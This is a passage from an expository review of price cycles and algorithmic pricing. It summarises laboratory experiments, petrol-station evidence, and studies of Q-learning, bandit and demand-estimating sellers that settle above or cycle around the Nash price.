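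Averaging prices over time hides this movement, because the average over many cycles can look just like a fixed spread of prices, and even like the Nash equilibrium. Cason and colleagues compare this to a driver circling a city on a ring road, whose average position is downtown although the driver never goes there. They credit Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) with working out how learning can behave this way when an equilibrium is unstable.

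### Six sellers in a laboratory

Cason and colleagues tested both markets with people. They ran 39 separate markets, nearly all with six sellers. Nine used business professionals, over 40% of whom had set prices in their jobs, and the rest used students. Sellers could change their price at any time with a slider during periods of 90 or 150 seconds, while a computer played the buyers. In the full-information markets, each seller saw its rivals' prices and a line showing what it would earn at every possible price. In the others, sellers lacked the profit line, and in half of those markets they could not see rivals' prices either.

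In some periods, prices could move only at a limited speed. The ranges in the table cover the three speeds, and the last column shows how far prices typically swung from the centre of the cycle.

| Market | Median price in Nash equilibrium | Observed median | Size of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, full information | 1.48 | 1.47–1.50 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Stable, limited information | 1.48 | 1.53–1.55 | 0.08–0.09 |
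| Unstable, full information | 1.20 | 1.32–1.34 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Unstable, limited information | 1.20 | 1.36–1.39 | 0.11–0.13 |

In the stable market with full information, the time-averaged prices were very close to the equilibrium distribution, apart from a cluster at the maximum of 1.80. In the unstable market, the spread of prices was about the same as in equilibrium, but the prices were higher.

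Yet prices kept cycling in both. Cason and colleagues tracked the median price and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. When prices were high, undercutting pulled both measures down. A few sellers then stopped undercutting and jumped to high prices, which widened the gap, and the median rose as others followed. Roughly four in five of the market's passes through a checkpoint on this loop were in the direction that learning theory predicts. The cycles were about as consistent in the second half of a period as in the first.

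These sellers did not occupy price niches. They changed their target price in 51% of the recorded 0.4-second intervals, and their average profits were similar, ranging from 126 to 164.

The persistent cycles in the stable market count against the theory, which predicted that they would die out. Six people never adjust as smoothly as the infinite population the theory assumes, so their random moves may keep restarting a cycle that would otherwise fade. The larger cycles in the unstable market do fit the theory.

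Sellers were also slower to cut prices than to raise them. They left their price unchanged 43% of the time when the most profitable price was above their own, and 53% of the time when it was below. Cason and colleagues suggest this is because a price cut lowers profit until it takes the seller below a rival. Someone who drags the slider down a little sees profit fall and may stop too soon. The slower cuts may help explain why prices in the unstable market stayed above the prediction.

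### Petrol stations

Retail petrol is the best-known real market with cycling prices. Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2022), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, had research assistants examine three-month graphs of stations' daily margins (retail price minus wholesale price). The assistants judged that margins were cycling in 61% of the graphs from Western Australia, where the data run from 2001 to 2020. In New South Wales and Germany, where three assistants had to agree, the shares were 71% and 40%.

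Because the graphs show margins, changes in wholesale prices don't explain the pattern. But the assistants looked only for repetition, which has several possible causes. Many German stations, for example, raise prices every evening and lower them during the day. Holt and colleagues think such a fixed schedule is more likely to be price discrimination than an Edgeworth cycle. In Canadian studies cited by Bos and colleagues, large firms tended to start the price rises and small firms led the cuts, which looks more like undercutting.

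It is also unclear whether cycles help buyers. In both Australian states, Holt and colleagues found higher average margins in graphs with cycles than in graphs without them, but in Germany they found lower margins. Some automatic methods of detecting cycles gave the wrong direction for this difference. A cycle by itself is therefore weak evidence of either collusion or vigorous competition.

### Boom and bust among sellers with fixed prices

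In the cycles described so far, a seller raises its price because it expects to gain. Mitchell and Ackland produced cycles in which no seller changes its price. Their 2008 model keeps the line of sellers and most of its rules but drops the fixed rounds. Buyers and sellers act in random order, with each buyer making one purchase and each seller paying one overhead per time step on average.

γ is the chance per time step that an empty site is refilled. Several price bands still coexisted when γ was below about 0.5, and prices stayed near cost when it was above about 0.8. At values in between, the average price rose and fell indefinitely. With copying errors of up to 0.04, the average usually moved between about 0.6 and 1.3, with occasional peaks near 2.

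The slow fall in prices comes from ordinary undercutting. When most sellers charge similar prices, the cheaper ones win more buyers, so they survive and are copied. But a lower average price supports fewer sellers. A drop in the average from 1.3 to 0.6 reduces the share of occupied sites from about 65% to 30%, according to Mitchell and Ackland's approximate rule.

Prices rise again because the empty sites leave many buyers with only one seller in reach. A few expensive sellers have survived the fall on capital they built up earlier. For example, one that charges 8 and has saved 40 can pay 20 overheads without making a sale. With so many neighbouring sites empty, these sellers make sales again, and new sellers move into the empty sites and copy their prices. Each sale covers several overheads, so the new sellers survive too, and the average price rises quickly. Once the sites are full, undercutting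 becomes profitable again.

Mitchell and Ackland confirmed this by tracing which seller each newcomer had copied. At the bottom of a cycle, an expensive "franchise" (a seller and all those descended from it by copying) often consisted of the original seller alone. It grew as prices rose. The newer members had saved less and mostly failed when prices fell, while the founder could last through many cycles.

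Cycles vary in length because they depend on which expensive sellers happen to spread first. The higher those sellers' price, the longer undercutting takes to bring the average back down. The cycle can end for good if every expensive seller goes bankrupt, which is more likely in a small market, as with the price bands.

Random timing lets some expensive sellers survive periods without sales, because a seller has about a 37% chance of paying no overhead in a given time step instead of paying it every round. This change turned steady prices near cost into a permanent cycle of boom and bust for γ between roughly 0.6 and 0.8.

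### Price steps and outdated information

Whether prices settle can also depend on the size of the smallest possible price change. Wadhwa, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices*, simulated two manufacturers that took turns choosing the most profitable price given the other's current price. Each had a fixed operating cost and some loyal customers, while other customers bought from whichever manufacturer was cheaper. Prices settled when they could move only in steps of 5 or 0.8, but cycled when the step was 0.02.

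With price steps of 0.8, both manufacturers can settle at a price of 8, where each earns 11.0. Cutting to 7.2 would win all the customers who compare prices, but the lower margin would reduce profit to 8.5. Charging 11.2 and relying on loyal customers would earn 10.0.

With steps of 0.02, a manufacturer can win the same customers by charging 7.98, which raises its profit to 16.5. Undercutting therefore continues until the price is about 7.4. A manufacturer then earns more by jumping to about 11.1 and serving only its loyal customers, and the cycle begins again. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that if the step is small enough, no pair of fixed prices at which both manufacturers operate is an equilibrium. The jump is profitable only because of the loyal customers, so the result does not carry over to the basic Bertrand game.

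Learning programs can cycle because their information is out of date. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, studied 100 Q-learners that never stop exploring. The learners choose among three routes through a road network, so the evidence is about congestion, not prices. In the Nash equilibrium everyone takes the same shortcut, and each trip takes 2 time units. If they split evenly between the other two routes, each trip would take 1.5.

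Each learner picked a random route 1% of the time. Average travel time repeatedly dropped towards 1.5 and then crept back up towards 2, in an inverted Edgeworth cycle. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to delay. With bandit feedback, a learner updates only its estimate for the route it just took, so its other estimates reflect traffic that may have changed long ago. When learners updated their estimates for all three routes at once and at the same speed, the cycles could disappear.

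Klein found in 2021 that Q-learners that take turns setting prices can reach Edgeworth cycles, but those learners gradually stopped exploring. Carissimo and colleagues expect that Q-learners that keep exploring would also cycle in Bertrand competition, though they call this an open question. The cycles they found were strongest when all the learners updated their estimates quickly. In that case, a single learner could shorten its own trips by updating much more slowly than the rest, so designers tuning their own programs would tend to move away from the settings that produce the cycles.

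## The case that learners settle together above the Nash price

In most pricing studies, Q-learners explore less and less over time and then usually settle, often well above the Nash price, though they may keep cycling if they never stop exploring. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) made the influential argument that each program keeps its price high because it learns that undercutting brings retaliation. Other researchers have since reproduced the high prices but disagree about whether retaliation sustains them.

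### How a Q-learner judges an undercut

Calvano and colleagues used tabular Q-learners, which keep their estimates in a table. There were 15 possible prices, so two sellers could have charged 225 different pairs of prices in the previous round. The table has a row for each pair and a column for each price the seller could charge now, which makes 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total future profit from charging p after the pair of prices s. When the seller has charged p and seen the new pair s′, it applies the usual Q-learning update to that one entry:

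Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ · max Q(s′, ·)],

where the maximum is the highest estimate in the new row. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

With these values, a seller on the ten-price grid could learn not to undercut. Suppose both sellers charged 0.6 in the last round. Sharing that price forever is worth 0.30 / (1 − 0.95) = 6, and suppose the seller's estimate for cutting to 0.5 is also 6. It tries the cut and earns 0.50. Its rival has matched such cuts before, so the best estimate in the new row is only 5, the value of sharing 0.5 forever. The estimate for the cut becomes 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.50 + 0.95 × 5), or about 5.89. This is below 6, so the seller goes back to 0.6, even though the cut earned 0.20 more that round than sharing 0.6 would have.

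The sellers charged a random price with probability e^(−βt) in round t, and otherwise the price with the highest estimate in the current row. With β at 0.000004, as in the main experiment, they chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million.

### The evidence for punishment

The two sellers offered imperfect substitutes, with a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs at each setting of α and β, and counted a pair as settled when neither seller's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 rounds. Depending on the setting, average profits ended 70% to 90% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. In the main experiment, 28% of pairs settled on the same constant price, 37% settled on two different constant prices, and the rest settled into a cycle of prices, usually two rounds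 long.

To find out why nobody undercut, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both sellers follow their tables again. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices typically returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

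Other results pointed to punishment. When δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, as expected if the prospect of later losses keeps prices up. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point.

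### An audit of frozen sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and then switched off learning and exploration. Prices averaged 0.67 on the scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. When one seller was forced to undercut for one round, prices showed the familiar drop and recovery, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then ran tests that a seller with a working punishment rule should pass.

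| Test | What a punishment rule would lead one to expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | Probably no retaliation | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Match a seller with a program that cooperates until undercut, then charges the Nash price forever | The seller keeps its price high | 77% of sellers undercut within four rounds |
| Match sellers with strangers from other training runs | Prices stay high | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
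| Calculate the most profitable way to play against the partner | No gain over current play | An average gain of 17.5% |

The reaction to price rises, which Epivent and Lambin had found earlier, doesn't by itself rule out punishment, because a rule could punish any departure from the usual prices, upward or downward. But the recovery has a simpler explanation. Once the tables are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so play must eventually repeat. In 89% of the pairs of trained learners, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices came back after any disturbance, whether or not it was an undercut.

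Training did produce part of this pattern. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials and took five rounds on average, while pairs with randomly filled tables returned in only 70% of trials and took 14. The table was also large enough to hold a punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in the same format, and both worked.

The strongest evidence against the punishment account comes from calculating the best deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one seller's table fixed and worked out the other's most profitable price in each of the 225 situations, taking every later reaction into account. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one pair. A one-round undercut usually loses money because the seller then goes back to its old behavior, but a seller that planned for its partner's reactions could earn much more.

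This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of the pairs in their main experiment reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and that sellers gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation allowed for one changed price followed by a return to the old behavior, but this depends on their reading of the procedure. They also stopped training after 2 million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for each pair to stabilize. When they trained five pairs to the original standard, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%, which is still large, though five pairs is a small sample.

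### What kind of outcome the high price is

If the gains from deviating are real, the high price is a habit that two particular sellers learned together and no longer test against alternatives. It is not an equilibrium, because at least one seller in nearly every pair could earn more by deviating. Nor is it an agreement enforced by retaliation, because the best deviation is still profitable after the other seller retaliates.

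Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player is right about what happens in actual play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. As exploration fades, the sellers keep updating the table entries for prices they already charge, but most of the table still reflects a few early experiments. A profitable plan exists, but neither seller tries enough unusual prices to find it.

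Pairing sellers with new rivals would disrupt their above-Nash pricing, though perhaps only briefly. When Calvano and colleagues rematched sellers and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, even without random exploration.

More advanced learners may come closer to real punishment. The sellers in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. They needed about 50,000 rounds, compared with around a million for Calvano and colleagues' sellers. A forced one-round undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, which Frick takes as evidence of mutual best responses. But the same test missed the profitable plans in the audit. The average profit gain was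 about 30%, less than the 40% that sellers would get by pricing uniformly at random.

### Learners that never see what undercutting earns

High prices also occur among learners that have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish a rival for cutting its price. These learners misestimate what a lone price cut would earn.

The simplest case is two identical copies of UCB, the pairing that kept prices high in the round robin. Suppose both start by trying each price on the ten-price grid once, in the same order. They both charge 0.1 and earn 0.05, then both charge 0.2 and earn 0.10, and so on up to 1.0, where each earns 0.50. Each copy's highest recorded profit is now at 1.0. Neither has any record that charging 0.9 against a rival at 1.0 would earn 0.90, because the two have never charged different prices.

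Hansen, Misra and Pai reported high prices among UCB sellers in 2021. According to Bichler and colleagues, this happened only when profits contained little random noise, because more noise could put the two sellers out of sync. In their own tests, UCB sellers broke ties at random and still reached high prices on average, but the results varied widely from run to run.

Learners that experiment at random and independently can also end up linked. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. Take two Q-learners that care only about current profit and can charge 0.2 or 0.3:

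1. While both charge 0.3, each earns 0.15 and estimates the value of 0.3 accordingly.
2. Occasional experiments with 0.2 earn 0.20, so the estimate for 0.2 rises until one seller switches to it.
3. The other seller now earns nothing at 0.3 and soon switches too. Both then earn 0.10, and their estimates for 0.2 fall.
4. Neither seller charges 0.3 any more, except in rare experiments, so its estimate stays close to the old level. When the estimate for 0.2 drops below it, both sellers return to 0.3 at nearly the same time.

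Each seller has judged the prices 0.3 and 0.2 mostly by rounds in which its rival charged the same price. It therefore compares a profit of 0.15 at the higher price with 0.10 at the lower one, although cutting to 0.2 while its rival charges 0.3 would earn 0.20. The sellers spend much of their time at 0.3 but never stay there permanently, because they keep experimenting and finding that a cut earns more.

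The link depends on sellers learning slowly about prices they rarely charge. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a learner updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, it avoids these cycles and learns not to play dominated strategies, which are choices worse than some alternative whatever the rival does.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had observed the same contrast in simulations. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise it, short-sighted Q-learners priced competitively when they also calculated what other prices would have earned. At a shared price of 0.3, a seller that does this sees in every round that 0.2 would have earned more. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that spontaneous coupling can sustain the high prices in Asker and colleagues' market when sellers update only their estimate for the price they charged.

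Sellers don't need full information to avoid this error. Exp3 gets only bandit feedback, but it gives extra weight to results from prices it rarely charges, so on average it learns about every price at the same speed.

### A learner against a seller that plans around it

In these examples, high prices arise because sellers misjudge what other prices would earn. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high even when one seller learns well and the other, the optimiser, optimises against it. The learner has full information and can use any no-external-regret algorithm. The optimiser draws its price from the same lottery in every round, whatever the learner does, so its strategy can't include a threat.

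An optimiser can raise prices even by simply choosing its own price at random. Suppose costs are zero, one unit sells in each round, and the optimiser draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. A learner charging p undercuts the optimiser with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it settles at p = 0.5, where its average earnings peak at 0.25. The optimiser earns 0.125 on average, and buyers pay an average of 0.375, compared with a Nash price of zero.

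The optimiser can do better by drawing its price from the lottery between 0.37 and 1 that marked the limit for two sellers without external regret. A learner then earns about 0.37 from any price in that range. With a slight adjustment to the lottery, the optimiser can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The results are:

| Optimiser's price | Share of rounds | Who sells | Average price paid | Contribution to seller's average profit |
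|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Learner | Just below 1 | 0.37 |
| Between 0.37 and 1 | 63% | Optimiser | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Buyers pay 0.74 on average, about what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically. Their theorems have smaller constants but cover many more cases. If the optimiser earns at least what random pricing would earn, both sellers get a share of monopoly profit that doesn't vanish as the price grid becomes finer.

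The optimiser could earn nearly 1 in any single round by charging just less than the learner. If it kept doing so, though, the learner would discover that lower prices earned more and would lower its own price. The learner's ordinary adjustment therefore gives the optimiser a reason not to undercut. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner has no swap regret, the optimiser can draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution such that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. High prices can therefore persist without threats or a failure to optimise.

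Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the word "collusion". Hartline argues that collusion needs at least two participants, and here only the optimiser behaves non-competitively. The learner is only responding to the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm would. Hartline also disputes that the optimiser's behavior is reasonable, because regulators would have to restrain planning around a rival's future reactions in order to keep prices competitive.

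The disagreement matters more for enforcement than for prices. Buyers pay the same 0.74 whichever label is right, but a rule against collusion might not cover a market in which one seller has done nothing wrong. Hartline adds that a regulator could struggle to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market from one that prices badly.

### Petrol stations and handwritten rules

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software. According to Frick, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted it, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. Better demand estimates should have helped a lone adopter too, so the results suggest that the interaction between programs raised prices.

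They do not identify the mechanism. Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, and the higher margins could have come from retaliation, linked errors or rules someone wrote deliberately. Simulated Q-learners also learn too slowly to fit the timing well. Margins at the stations rose over a couple of years, while prices there changed about once an hour. At that pace, a million rounds of learning would take 114 years, and even Frick's 50,000 would take nearly six.

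People can also produce high prices by writing rules, without a learning algorithm. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) tested 966 participants in 483 pairs, using a dashboard modelled on commercial software for online sellers. Each participant chose a starting price from 2 to 10, a pricing rule for when they had made the last sale and another for when they had not. The rules then competed for 50 rounds, with sellers taking turns to change price. Each pair played five games and could revise its rules between them. Costs were zero, the seller with the lower price made the sale, and the one-shot Nash price was 2.

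Hillenbrand and colleagues varied the help participants received. They also took the rules from the first game and calculated how each would have done against rules from participants who had only the dashboard. The last column of the table gives the resulting prices.

| Help provided | Average price | Average price against dashboard-only rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Neutral advice from a language model | 3.52 | 3.18 |
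| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Warning and advice from a language model | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 3.53 |
| Warning and one recommended rule | 5.28 | 3.86 |

The recommended rule was tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10, and participants could select it with one click. About 40% of the rules in that group were of the tit-for-tat type, compared with 8% in the dashboard-only group. Higher starting prices accounted for much of the increase in all the groups with a warning, and average prices showed no trend across the five games. The participants therefore mostly started high and chose rules that did not undercut, rather than drifting upwards through trial and error.

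Unlike the frozen Q-learners, these sellers could support a high price in equilibrium. They committed to their rules before each game, so a rule to match price cuts was certain to be carried out. Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated the outcome of every possible contest between the 67,068 distinct strategies and found that any price from 2 to 10 could be a Nash equilibrium.

High prices again depended partly on which rules were matched. The recommended rule raised prices by 1.85 within its own group but by only 0.63, about a third as much, against dashboard-only rules. Some of the effect remained against dashboard-only rules because a written rule works the same way against any opponent.

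### How far the result extends

Sceptics reply that most high-price results come from a few algorithms playing against copies of themselves. Bichler and colleagues found that mixed pairs of bandit algorithms priced at or near the Nash level, and that the high prices among UCB sellers fell considerably with more than three sellers. They also see no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and consider it too slow for changing markets.

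The point about more sellers is weaker for Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Allowing more exploration to make up for the larger Q-table raised the three-seller figure to nearly 75%. Having one seller enter and leave at random disrupted coordination more. The profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable fraction of cases.

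The number of allowed prices may matter too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained every pair for 2 million rounds and found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, but they trained each pair until it stabilised. Some of the fall that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found may therefore reflect unfinished training rather than a lasting effect of the finer grid.

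The sceptics' reply is therefore more reassuring if competing firms use different software. Bichler and colleagues cite a count of more than 130 companies selling 185 pricing algorithms in 2021, which suggests variety across the industry. But rivals in one market may buy from the same provider, and Hillenbrand and colleagues found the highest prices when both sellers received the same recommendation.

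## Whether continued experimentation removes prices away from Nash

In some models, prices stay away from Nash even while sellers keep experimenting. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, by Light and Wang, finds this for sellers whose experiments coincide. In Mitchell and Ackland's model, where sellers are arranged along a line, price bands persist although every newcomer tries a slightly different price from the one it copied. Q-learners, however, usually settle at high prices only after they have almost stopped exploring. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) attribute prices away from Nash to sellers no longer trying alternatives, and call such prices "failures to learn".

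### How far an experiment reaches

Pure copying cannot bring back a price that has disappeared. *Evolutionary Minority Games* describes the result in a game where the less popular choice wins. A finite number of players who copy each other end up in a few groups, each using a strategy that happened to survive the early rounds.

Experimentation prevents this when agents can try any level or price. In *Collaborate, compete and share* (2008), agents copy each other's level of effort and occasionally pick a level at random. The population never stays concentrated at one level, because a random pick eventually starts a group at another level that takes over. In the models where copying selects Nash prices, an experimenting seller can also try any allowed price.

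On Mitchell and Ackland's line, by contrast, copying errors are at most Δ, and sellers priced between the bands at 1 and 2 usually fail. Suppose that newcomers copy each seller at these in-between prices 0.8 times on average before it fails. The expected number of its descendants that ever reach a price h higher is then at most about e^(−θh), where θ solves

0.8 · sinh(θΔ) / (θΔ) = 1

and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. When Δ is 0.04, the chance of climbing from 1 to 2 is about one in 7 trillion. A market with 100,000 sites and γ at ½ has about 29,000 newcomers per round, so this would happen roughly once in 240 million rounds. When Δ is 0.25, the chance is about one in 110, and some line of copiers would make it almost every round.

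Experimenting with prices further from the current one would not necessarily bring this market closer to Nash. Mitchell and Ackland (2008) explain that expensive sellers do not help each other survive, so even a lone experimenter charging 2 could last if it landed in a gap between cheap sellers. Below γ = ½, occasional random prices should therefore break up the state in which everyone charges close to cost, and bring back expensive bands that had died out by chance. Their model does not include such experiments, so this prediction is untested.

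### How long a losing state can last

Stochastic stability identifies the state a market occupies almost all the time as experiments become vanishingly rare, but not how long the market takes to reach it. Suppose a market leaves one state only when three particular sellers experiment in the same round, and leaves another only when four do. If each seller independently experiments in 1% of rounds, the first state lasts a million rounds on average and the second 100 million. In the long run, the market spends about 99% of its time in the second state. But a market that starts in the first state stays there for about 19 years on average if sellers change prices every ten minutes.

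When sellers experiment less often, the market spends a larger share of its time in the winning state in the long run, but takes longer to get there from the other state. If sellers experiment in 0.1% of rounds, the long-run share is 99.9%, but the market takes about 19,000 years to leave the other state.

People may also stop following the rule before reaching the long run that the theory describes. *From Imitation to Collusion* reports a laboratory quantity game that lasted 1,200 periods. Participants saw everyone's output and profit but did not know how profits were determined. Within 50 periods, output reached highly competitive levels, as the theory of copying predicts. It began to fall after 100 periods and eventually dropped far into the collusive range. The 60-round experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues would have ended before most of this change.

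### How ignoring a rival biases a demand estimate

Sellers that estimate demand can go wrong in a different way. Suppose a seller with no costs charges p, its rival charges q, and the seller's sales are

a − b·p + c·q,

plus random noise. The seller leaves out its rival and fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. Let r be the average increase in the rival's price, in those past data, when the seller's own price was 1 higher. Statisticians calculate r as the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own. The slope of the fitted line is then

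−b + c·r.

If the two prices tended to rise together, r is positive. When the seller raised its price, its rival's increase sent some buyers back to the seller, so the seller underestimates how many buyers it would lose by raising its price alone.

In the market from the discussion of imperfect substitutes, each seller sells 12 − 2p + q units at its own price p and its rival's price q. The Nash price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. Suppose both sellers have always charged the same price, 4 in some rounds and 6 in others. Each sold 8 units at 4 and 6 units at 6, so each concludes that sales are 12 − p and that the best price is 6. If one seller had raised its price from 4 to 6 alone, its sales would have dropped from 8 to 4. Once both charge 6, each sells exactly the 6 units it expected, so neither can detect the mistake from its data.

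Prices can also settle between these two extremes. On a straight demand line, profit is highest where sales equal the price times the steepness of the line. If both sellers rest at a shared price p, they sell a − (b − c)p each, and setting this equal to (b − c·r)p gives

p = a / (2b − c(1 + r)).

| r | Estimated loss of sales per unit of price (true value: 2) | Resting price | Profit of each seller |
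|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.43 | 29.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 (Nash) | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.80 | 34.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 (monopoly) | 36 |

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) analyses two such sellers. It finds that prices can settle at the Nash equilibrium, the cooperative price or many other points, depending on what the sellers know and where they start. At some of these points, sellers earn more than at Nash. According to Hansen, Misra and Pai's summary of the paper, prices converge to Nash if each seller already knows how its own price affects its sales and has to learn only the intercept. This fits the formula, because the error enters through the slope.

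Cooper and colleagues' sellers did not experiment. The high resting points might therefore disappear once sellers deliberately vary their prices.

### Experiments that fade and experiments that last

Wu and Zeevi add random demand and deliberate experiments to this setting. In each round, a seller fits its demand line to all its past data, calculates the best price, and adds a random amount to it. Some sellers ignore their rivals' prices and others include them in the estimate.

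A seller without competitors does well to experiment less as it learns. Wu and Zeevi prove that when every seller does this and ignores its rivals, average prices settle, but where they settle depends on chance. In three simulations with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended near the Nash price, one near the collusive price and one in between. When both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, most runs ended with prices above Nash. When one seller kept experimenting much more than the other, prices clustered tightly around Nash.

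The unequal case differs because r is divided by the variance of the seller's own price. If a seller's price varies ten times as widely as its rival's, its r cannot exceed 0.1, so it estimates its demand slope almost correctly. The rival's r has no such low limit, and the rival generally keeps earning less than its best reply would. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller will therefore try to experiment more than the others, until all of them experiment at a constant rate forever.

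The proof that prices converge to Nash requires experiments to be strong relative to the bias, but this condition seems stricter than necessary. Wu and Zeevi simulated 18 markets with three to ten sellers in which the condition failed by a wide margin, and prices still approached Nash in all of them.

Constant experimentation costs each seller b times the variance of its experiments per round. In the example market, randomly adding or subtracting 0.5 costs 0.5 per round out of a Nash profit of 32. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in the estimate can avoid this cost by letting its experiments fade. Wu and Zeevi compared average revenues in a market of two sellers where the Nash revenue was 3.19:

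| Market | Seller that ignores its rival | Seller that models its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both ignore, large experiments | 2.99 each | – |
| Both ignore, small experiments | 3.16 each | – |
| One of each | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| One of each, and the modelling seller foresees its rival's exact price | 3.14 | 3.41 |
| Both model | – | 3.19 each |

In this comparison, modelling the rival is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two sellers that both do so reach Nash.

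The comparison assumes that a seller that ignores its rivals experiments forever. If two such sellers gradually stop experimenting on the same schedule, both may earn more than at Nash, and would then have a reason not to change. Each could still gain by changing its price. In the example market, each earns 35 at a shared price of 5, and one that switched to 4.25 would earn about 36.1 until its rival responded. But a seller that ignores its rivals may never discover this.

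It is also unclear how many firms make the choice that Wu and Zeevi recommend. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a version of Hansen and colleagues' paper, cites a 2016 estimate by Chen and colleagues that only 2.4% of the Amazon sellers they studied used pricing algorithms that considered competitors' prices. That estimate is a decade old, and many of the other sellers may have used no algorithm.

Lasting experiments lead to Nash except in the row with perfect foresight. There, the modelling seller responds to each of its rival's experiments in the same round, so the two prices always move together in the rival's data. By Wu and Zeevi's formula, prices settle at about 1.98 and 1.84, above the Nash price of 1.79. Software that matches a rival's price almost instantly could have a similar effect.

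### Experiments that stop

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that experiment only at the start. Each seller first draws random prices, independently of its rivals. It then always charges the price that looks best on its fitted line, which it refits after every round. The early experiments could represent the years before a firm automated its pricing.

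Prices may not go to Nash even when sellers experiment independently, which makes r zero. For example, suppose demand has no noise and two sellers in the example market spend the first four rounds trying every combination of the prices 2.9 and 3.1.

| Round | Price both sellers charge | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2.9 or 3.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 5.67 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 5.97 | 0.996 |

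After round 4, each seller has correctly estimated its demand slope as −2 and moves to 3.75, its best reply to the rival's average price of 3. It expects to sell 7.5 units but sells 8.25 because the rival also raised its price, and it concludes that buyers care less about price than it had thought. This joint move was much larger than the earlier experiments, so it dominates the next estimate. By round 7 both sellers are almost at the monopoly price.

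Baek and colleagues prove a general version of this result for long periods of experimentation followed by long periods without it. Prices end above Nash if every seller's average early price was above its best reply to its rivals' average, or if every seller's average early price was below that best reply. In the example market, averages of 4.5 and 5.1 meet this condition, but averages of 3 and 5 do not. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of averages meet this condition.

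When all sellers begin with the same average price and very small experiments, the theorem gives the final price exactly. Sellers that begin below the Nash price end at the monopoly price, while those that begin between the Nash and monopoly prices end at their starting price. For example, sellers that start at 5 first move down together towards 4.25. This joint movement raises r, and when r reaches 0.6, a price of 5 looks best to them.

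Random demand makes the outcome less predictable. Baek and colleagues ran simulations in a market that matches the example except for its units. When the early average corresponded to 3.96, just below Nash, about a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price and the rest ended close to the monopoly price. Larger early experiments kept prices closer to Nash.

They also simulated sellers in a model of the Greater Boston rental market, with varied apartments and costs and a more realistic demand curve. Rents again quickly ended up above the Nash level for a wide range of starting conditions. The simulation treats observed rents as the Nash benchmark, so it doesn't show that actual rents in Boston are too high.

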